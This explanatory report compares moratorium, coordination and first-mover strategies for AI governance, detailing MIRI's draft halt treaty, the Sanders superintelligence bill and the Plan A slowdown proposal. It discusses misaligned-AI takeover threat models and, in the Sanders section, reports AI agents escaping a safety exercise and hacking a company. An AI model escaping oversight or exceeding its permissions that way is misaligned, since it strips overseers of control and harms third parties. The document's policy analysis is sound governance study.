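# Theories of victory for AI governance: moratorium, coordination and first-mover approaches compared

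## What a theory of victory is and how analysts classify them

A theory of victory for AI governance is an account of how the world could safely get through the development of very powerful AI. It describes a safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. AI governance means the laws, treaties, institutions and company rules that people use to steer how AI is built and used. People in the field hold very different views of what success would look like.

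Most proposals follow one of three routes. A moratorium is an enforced halt to AI development beyond a stated limit, lasting until developers and governments meet agreed conditions. Under coordination, development continues, but companies or states agree on its rules, safeguards or speed. Pacing, a form of coordination, deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In a first-mover strategy, one state or alliance aims to build the most powerful AI first and use its lead to make the world safe. Supporters of all three mostly fear the same disasters but disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control, and which agreements rival governments would sign and honour.

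### Basic concepts

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), that AI smarter than the smartest humans could arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. A timeline is the time a forecaster expects to pass before AI reaches a stated level of capability.

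Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard that is for powerful systems. Estimates of this difficulty vary widely. MIRI's team think a solution may take decades, because developers cannot inspect the goals that form inside their systems during training. A misaligned system pursues something its developers did not intend. If it is also capable enough to take power from people and keep it, the result is what writers on the subject call loss of control.

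Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which can then speed up the research further. This could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. The largest possible lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on all rivals by technological, military or economic means. A government that believes it can gain such an advantage has a reason to race for it, and its rivals then have a reason to race as well or to interfere.

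Compute is the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Most plans for limiting AI begin with compute because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of these chips, which inspectors can count. Such plans also need verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others comply.

### From war planning to AI

The phrase "theory of victory" comes from military strategy. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence analysis, defines theories of victory as "causal stories about how to defeat an adversary". A planner works out the conditions under which the enemy will stop fighting, and then how to shape the conflict to bring about those conditions.

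Theories of victory can disagree about why the same adversary would stop fighting, as they do for a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) weigh two leading candidates: denial, which means preventing the attacker from achieving its objective, and military cost imposition, which means doing enough damage elsewhere that the attacker gives up. They prefer denial because it offers a good chance of success while keeping escalation in check, and because planners would struggle to find targets damaging enough to make the attacker give up but not so damaging that it escalates.

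Military writers usually keep this claim separate from the strategy built on it. *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, another War on the Rocks article ("blue" is military shorthand for one's own side), states that a theory of victory is not a strategy. *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, says the theory explains why a strategy will work, while others work out how. Its example is George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containing the Soviet Union. American national strategy changed repeatedly between 1948 and 1991, but Kennan's idea of why the United States would prevail stayed at its core.

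In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, published Katzke and Bullock's essay *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*. It defines a theory of victory as an "endgame", meaning the end state, plus a story about how to get there, so the strategy is part of the theory. This change suits AI governance because there is no enemy who could surrender and people disagree about the end state, so a theory has to specify it. In a war, both sides have a fair idea of what winning means, and planners can concentrate on how to bring it about.

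Katzke and Bullock give two practical reasons for working this way. First, the field has mostly framed its task as a list of dangers to avoid, and they think it is easier to plan towards one outcome than away from many. They compare this to chess, where a beginner does better to learn one sound arrangement of the pieces than to memorise every opening trap. Second, they think it would make the field's work more coherent, since work against one danger can make another worse, and organisations may be pursuing incompatible end states without noticing.

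### The tests a theory must pass

An end state must provide existential security, meaning that the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible for a very long time. Katzke and Bullock reject the view that people can go on managing some level of risk for ever. Any risk that stays above a negligible level makes catastrophe all but certain, given enough time. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant *p* each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the expected time to failure is 1/*p* years. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At a thousand years, *p* is 0.1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe within the first century is still about 10 per cent. At three hundred years, it is about 28 per cent, which few people would call negligible, so the lower end of their range is too lenient for their own definition.

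They apply the test to nuclear deterrence and find that it fails. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this peace depends on nuclear powers acting rationally, which nobody can guarantee for centuries.

A good end state needs more than safety from AI, which a stable world dictatorship might also provide. It must also keep humanity's options open, so that people can take their time deciding how humanity should flourish and what long-term relationship with AI they want. Analysts call the opposite "lock-in", where nobody can later change the values or institutions in place.

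The strategy itself must be plausible and prescribe action. Katzke and Bullock's example of an implausible strategy is persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI for good, but hoping for one doesn't prescribe action because it gives nobody anything to do.

Finally, the whole theory should hold up across scenarios. A scenario is one combination of uncertain facts, such as a short timeline with hard alignment, or a long timeline with easy alignment. Convergence's companion essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes the general method of evaluating each strategy in several plausible futures instead of only the most likely one. Katzke and Bullock doubt that any single plan will do well in all of them. They expect a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, with one endgame and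 strategy if alignment is hard and another if it is easy.

A long enough list of conditional plans will cover every case, but people can act on it only if they can tell in time which case they are in. Governments may have to commit before they know how hard alignment is. For that situation, Katzke and Bullock recommend measures that serve several theories at once, such as raising public awareness of the risks and strengthening the organisations that work on governance. If few such measures exist, they favour committing to one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

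### Three end states, and the AI Leviathan

Convergence Analysis classifies theories of victory mainly by their end state, meaning what finally removes the danger. In a moratorium, nobody builds the dangerous systems. This is secure for as long as it holds, and it keeps options open because governments can lift the moratorium once safeguards exist. Its main weakness is plausibility, because every actor able to continue development would have to refrain despite the military and economic rewards, and international institutions would need effective control over compute.

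The second end state is an "AI Leviathan", named after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Here advanced AI itself enforces a monopoly on the further development of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the idea in the book *Superintelligence*, reasoning that an agency able to enforce treaties on rival states' vital security interests would in effect have to be a single global power. Samuel Hammond, who wrote the essay series *AI and Leviathan*, feared both the Leviathan, with its total surveillance, and the collapse of states that might come without one.

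A Leviathan could arise if the first actor to build sufficiently powerful AI used its advantage to stop everyone else, or if several actors set one up together because they feared a world of competing AI powers. Either way, it would solve the moratorium's main problem, enforcement. But a Leviathan is itself a powerful AI system and may be misaligned.

Katzke and Bullock write that a Leviathan is not worth attempting if the first such AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. This rule looks mistaken, because the chance of misalignment should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose a moratorium has a 90 per cent chance of success and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. The rule does not exclude the Leviathan, although the Leviathan would fail five times as often as the moratorium. Even the corrected rule assumes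 that the two failures are equally bad and that an aligned Leviathan would work.

The other difficulty is lock-in. If the enforcer's builders make a mistake, nobody may be able to correct it. Hammond argued for a "bounded" Leviathan that stays under human control, but whoever controls it could misuse it or weaken the enforcement it was built to provide. Katzke and Bullock admit that the plan doesn't specify who should build the enforcer, when it should receive its powers, or how anyone would establish what humanity's collective interests are.

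The third is defensive acceleration, a term coined by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It means developing and spreading protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, until defence has a lasting lead over attack. Katzke and Bullock think it may work better as a complement to a moratorium than alone. MIRI's team are more pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

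### Sorting by strategy and by who is in control

Other analysts begin with what governments should do in the coming years. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), Martin and colleagues divide current advocacy into three strategies. Cooperative Development relies on national and international regulation to keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that many widely deployed aligned systems protect against misaligned or misused ones. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a coalition of allies takes over AI companies, formally or in effect, and accelerates development to gain a dominant position. Global Moratorium slows or pauses the most advanced development to buy time. In their analysis, the best strategy depends on timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

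Analysts also consider how easily a government could switch from one approach to another. Cooperative Development can tighten step by step into a moratorium, or give way to a race. Going back from a race to cooperation is much harder, because the race will have destroyed trust. Lifting a moratorium is also dangerous, because if chips kept improving while research stood still, AI capabilities could jump as soon as research resumed.

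MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios, classified by the geopolitical response to advanced AI. MIRI's team favour Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world (the "off switch") and later use it. The halt could last decades, until researchers have justified confidence that development can safely resume. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the world of May 2025, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far.

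The team rated each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe. Misuse here means terrorists or other malicious or careless people causing mass harm with AI.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

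These ratings are judgements by people who had already chosen their preferred scenario, and they are based on general descriptions rather than a model or data. They also leave out how likely each scenario is to succeed, so the four columns show the risks of a successful halt but not those of a failed attempt at one. The team do list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, along with "not a complete strategy", since they leave largely open how AI development should proceed afterwards.

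The scenarios can turn into one another. MIRI's team do not expect Light-Touch to last, because they think governments will step in once AI matters enough to national security. Threat of Sabotage could grow out of either Light-Touch or a US National Project if rivals became alarmed while the AI projects' security was still weak enough to breach. It would need so much mutual monitoring to remain stable that it might come to resemble an agreed off switch. A US National Project could also turn towards a halt if its leaders became frightened.

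The most detailed of the four classifications comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its report *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew et al.) describes nine "strategic visions", high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. The visions differ in the type and extent of government involvement, in how centralised AI development is, and in relations between states. *Visions of Victory*, a unit of BlueDot's AI governance course, reduces these to two axes: private versus government control, and centralised versus distributed development.

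Delaney and colleagues rate every vision on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They also rate feasibility, which MIRI's table does not. Red stands for high risk or low feasibility, green for the opposite, and yellow for anything in between. They call the ratings subjective, and three colours cannot distinguish a somewhat unlikely vision from a nearly hopeless one. Still, the feasibility rating makes it clear when a vision that would be very safe if achieved is unlikely to be achieved.

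Delaney and colleagues then ask which policies make sense under which visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is much less valuable to someone whose vision depends on an international balance of power. Katzke and Bullock had this kind of conflict in mind when they warned of incoherence, since one group can spend years widening a lead that another group's plan needs to be small. The choice between visions depends on disputed facts, including the pace of AI progress and how far AI will change relations between states.

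### How the classes overlap

The table below groups the categories from three of the classifications under moratorium, coordination and first-mover. The IAPS axes do not fit under these headings because, for example, a centralised project under government control might belong to one state racing for a lead or to many states working together.

| Classification | Moratorium | Coordination | First-mover | None of the three |
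|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Moratorium | AI Leviathan, if several actors create it; defensive acceleration, if states agree on what to hold back | AI Leviathan, if one actor creates it | Defensive acceleration through subsidies and research funding alone |
| Martin and colleagues | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development | Strategic Advantage | |
| MIRI | Off Switch and Halt | | US National Project | Light-Touch; Threat of Sabotage |

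MIRI's row has a gap under coordination because in none of its four scenarios does development continue under rules that states have agreed on and can check. The team allows for levels of an off switch, with halts of different length and scope, so a negotiated slowdown could perhaps count as partial use of it. But the four scenarios don't include the view that slowing down is both achievable and sufficient.

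Some entries fit none of the categories. Light-Touch describes a situation more than a plan, and MIRI's team know of no credible account of how it could remain stable. Threat of Sabotage restrains AI development as a moratorium would, but through fear instead of agreement. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments spend public money on being ready to act while placing negligible burdens on AI companies. It contrasts this approach with both a government-run AI project and the precautionary principle. BlueDot's course introduces it as a strategy for people who do not know which world they are in. By Convergence's tests, it is more a way of keeping several theories of victory available than a theory of victory itself. Other authors classify strategies differently. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization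 and co-production.

A proposal can also belong to two classes, because "moratorium" can describe an outcome while "first-mover" describes a way of reaching one. For example, a state that reached superintelligence first might use its advantage to impose a moratorium on all further development, much as Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States use its atomic monopoly to bring the bomb under central control. A treaty could lead to the same ban, but it would need rivals who are willing to sign and able to check on one another, whereas a first mover would need a lasting lead, an AI that obeys it, and no war in the meantime. MIRI's team adds that a halt imposed by one victorious power would leave that power in control of everybody else, while a treaty could bind all its members equally. Readers therefore need to know who would impose a moratorium, and how, to understand a plan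 that calls for one.

### Can there be a theory without past wars?

Critics have objected that the military analogy is fundamentally flawed. Theories of victory in war grew out of long study of what worked and what did not, but there is no record of the arrival of superintelligence to learn from. In these critics' view, the so-called theories of victory for AI governance are only strategies that have not been thought through.

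The objection overstates how much past experience military planners can draw on. The United States and China have never fought each other as nuclear powers, and the call for a theory of victory in War on the Rocks concerns such a war, which would demand a different mindset from the conflicts of the past three decades. *Reason for Victory* (2025), an article for officers in professional military education, defends a broad use of the word "theory" that includes assumptions based on limited evidence. It advises stating each theory and its causal element clearly, then asking what evidence supports or disconfirms it. Analysts can do the same for AI. Scenario planning exists for cases in which the past is a poor guide, and even where analysts cannot use history to test a whole theory, they can use it to test parts, such as whether states accept inspectors and how long a technological lead lasts.

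The critics' argument about espionage is stronger. Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped end the American atomic monopoly, and software is easier to copy than a bomb. Defenders of the first-mover idea answer that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could use it to keep spies and hackers out. That may be true once the advantage exists, but a thief would act earlier, while the leader is still building the system and has only ordinary security.

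## A treaty to halt superintelligence: the MIRI draft of 2025

The most detailed plan for a moratorium comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose preferred scenario is Off Switch and Halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Members would stop all work that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but could keep using existing AI systems. The team do not expect governments to sign the treaty soon, and offer it as an end goal, with smaller steps on the way, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

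### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China join first because most of the leading developers are there. The team estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so nearly every state has to take part. The team expect the two founders to offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction those that still refuse to join. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

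The two founders form an Executive Council, which makes decisions by consensus and may admit more members. A Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the technical limits. In an emergency its director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either founder can veto anything the technical body does. The draft falls short of the equal treatment that MIRI's team said a treaty could offer, because the United States and China alone could change the rules for everybody else.

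### Limits on training

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits the computation instead.

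| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Ban |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range must give the technical body its training code, supervised access to its data, and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also exempt projects it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

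These limits were already low in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model not far behind the best of that time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. The team chose a low figure to leave a margin for better algorithms. They added the rule on further training because anyone can download many of the older models. Governments cannot stop people from using those models but could stop major improvements to them.

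### Finding and watching the chips

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

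Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The team think this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

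Inspectors could install cameras in a monitored facility, measure its power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner reported it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a model, so chips with slow connections could still run models for users but not train large ones.

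### An example: a run the size of DeepSeek-V3

A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be three times the limit, and so illegal unless the technical body granted an exception. MIRI's team assume that each H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run would take 3 × 10²⁴ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × *N*) seconds on *N* chips. The table combines this calculation with the team's timetable for registering clusters and their view of how much satellites would help to find them.

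| H100s | Time for the run | Registration of clusters this size | Help from satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 hours | Day 1 | Much |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | Day 1 | Much |
| 1,000 | 35 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 351 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 6 years | Year 2 | None |

If the laboratory used 1,000 chips in a registered facility, inspectors would have several chances to notice during the 35 days. The chips would exchange far more data than they would need to run a finished model, and the work would not match what the laboratory had declared.

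A secret cluster of that size would be harder to find. A thousand H100s use about 700 kilowatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, which is too little to stand out in electricity monitoring. Investigators would rely mainly on sales records, surveillance of the black market, and whistleblowers, to whom member states must offer asylum. A credible tip could lead to a "challenge inspection", which requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours. The laboratory could not make the run legal by dividing the chips among 63 buildings, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster.

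The timetable has a gap for small clusters. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster of chips above the limit, but the team's plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. In two years, a hidden cluster of just under 100 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 twice.

### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research, a step the team call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

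The restrictions cover research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, training it on scattered chips, and designing and manufacturing better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

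Checking compliance would involve monitoring researchers as well as hardware. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but the team admit that they might miss a few people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

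### Violations and withdrawal

A government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate.

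The team's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq, their other main example, had nuclear weapons. Strikes on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least believable against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

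A member may leave after twelve months' notice but must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. The team know that barriers to withdrawal can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

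### How the halt could end

The treaty has no end date. The team suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions are not in the treaty text. The council would have to agree on any amendment, so either founder could block an end to the halt.

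In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks green-lighting is harder to organise because countries might have to share their algorithms to judge one another's safety. A government with the best algorithms would have reason to refuse to share them. The MIRI draft already requires developers to show their code to the technical body, which passes information about the runs to both founders. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal, the United States and China would slow development under verification instead of stopping it, so they would have to deal with approvals from the start.

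### What has to be true for the plan to work

The case for a halt lasting decades requires that alignment be very hard, or at least that nobody can tell it isn't. The team point out that users can still bypass current models' safety rules, and that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but they do not try to prove that alignment is very hard. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

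Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the alignment research. The team reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be misaligned. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated research and considers it very important, but he adds that automated researchers would need time too. This supports some restraint even if the team are too pessimistic, though not necessarily decades of it.

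The American and Chinese governments must both come to believe the danger is real. The team wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will was missing but that governments should build the ability to halt anyway, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would slow down if others did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Each government would also have to believe that the other is afraid. If one government thinks the other expects to control superintelligence, it will expect the other to cheat. Researchers have examined this problem in detail using game models of the race.

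The treaty can work only if chips remain a bottleneck that inspectors can track. The team estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred secret clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to pass the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days. China is also developing its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors could monitor only with its government's cooperation.

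The halt must also outlast changes of government. A thirty-year halt would have to last through seven or eight American presidential elections. A single leader could not weaken the limits without consensus, but could still withdraw from the treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

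### Objections to a long halt

**Algorithms will need less and less computation.** The research ban is meant to prevent this, but Carlsmith thinks algorithms are much harder to restrain than chips because research is harder to monitor. If algorithms keep improving, any chips that escape control can do more each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. At a threefold improvement each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025. The limit that the team set below DeepSeek-V3 would therefore now permit a better model, although the technical body could lower it.

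**Capabilities could jump when the halt ends, as with any moratorium.** Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways restraint could do harm, since society would have had no time to adapt. The risk is lower under the draft than under a pause on training alone, because the draft also stops research on chips and algorithms and lets the council limit chip production. The danger is greater if the treaty collapses, because governments would then resume racing with whatever they had developed in secret.

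One objection is that armed forces will cheat. The draft allows lighter, more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, since militaries would not want foreign inspectors inside. This makes the treaty easier to sign but also makes violations easier to hide. Challenge inspections require the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The MIRI team responds that each country would still use its own intelligence agencies to look for violations, as in past arms control. A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors, and it would then have data centres ready to use. The team considered destroying all AI chips, since rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more, but decided that people would lose too much.

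One objection to the treaty is that enforcing it would help authoritarian governments. The MIRI team concedes that a government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply is hard to reconcile with their view that developers are not on course to align superintelligence, since nobody would control a misaligned system. It is more persuasive to readers who think alignment is easier, but they also have less reason to want a halt. Carlsmith fears that international restraint would concentrate power, and that unwise versions of it would let authoritarian states gain ground.

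**People will lose the benefits of better AI.** The team admit this, along with costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of America's lead, and the risk that inspectors leak secrets. Existing models and specialised systems would reduce the loss. Carlsmith notes that delay makes people alive today wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence, and that civilisation might need it sooner to protect itself from other dangers. Carlsmith still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a good deal of restraint. How much a halt gives up depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Delay gives up very little if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk is 10 per cent, delay postpones a probable good outcome, and a five-year halt is much easier to justify than a fifty-year one.

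### Political support

Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

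That month Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their announcement mentioned a recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, even if researchers had made no progress on alignment. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

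*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than MIRI's definition, which requires an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Without an agreement, the bill would impose a unilateral pause, which MIRI's team expected to gain about six months.

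The bill's most disputed clause, on "precursor" traits, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and its penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. This is a real flaw in the drafting, because if current models have a forbidden trait, the permanent ban already covers them and a temporary pause on advanced AI would add little. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by restricting new training while letting people run existing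 models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill, though his position is closer to its sponsors'. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a new agency and would accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill's chances in the Republican-controlled Congress were poor.

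In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans. The day before he first did so, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, Reason reports, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. This estimate is also a problem for MIRI's draft, which was meant to stop development before AI could do much of AI research and has inspectors look mainly for new training runs. Once existing models can speed up that research, inspectors must also monitor how people use them, which MIRI's team expected to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

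## A verified slowdown by the United States and China: the Plan A proposal of 2026

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development under mutual inspection, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen technical supplements. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Both worked on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which ended in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

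*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's launch statement, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its story assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other governments act as the authors think they really would. Plan A and the MIRI draft both depend on counting chips, but Plan A lets companies keep training better models. Its main ban is on AI systems doing AI research at full speed, which MIRI's team expected would be very hard for inspectors to monitor.

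### How the two governments reach a deal

In the scenario, AI in 2027 and 2028 is much like AI in 2026, only more capable and more profitable. Worry about jobs and a series of alarming new models make AI the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. The new president decides that the government cannot regulate American companies strictly while they are racing Chinese companies. In 2029, the president offers China a joint regime.

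In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained why each side might accept a verified slowdown. Americans who doubt that AI could escape control might still fear that a president or chief executive would use it to end democracy, or that a nuclear power would go to war before it fell hopelessly behind. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. They would want a deal if they came to see the danger, or if they realised that America's advantage in chips would keep them in second place.

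Each side also gives something up. American companies publish their algorithms, which helps China catch up, and China accepts terms that keep the United States ahead in compute. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal, because it is winning.

### What the deal limits

The central rule forbids an "intelligence explosion", meaning recursive self-improvement so fast that AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within months. Development stops completely for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment. It then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. When AI matches the best human experts in practically every profession, in the mid-2030s, the two countries halt again until researchers have solved the alignment problems that superintelligence would bring.

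During the slowdown, governments steer companies towards improving their models with larger training runs instead of new algorithms. A hidden project cannot copy a data centre, but it could use a new algorithm, because algorithms spread easily and nobody can uninvent them.

Under Plan A, the United States and China each regulate their own companies, and there is no world regulator. Each government sees what the other allows, and complains or threatens when something frightens it. Over a year or two, the two countries bring in the others that have major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain, and together they form a body called the Consortium.

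### Counting chips and watching data centres

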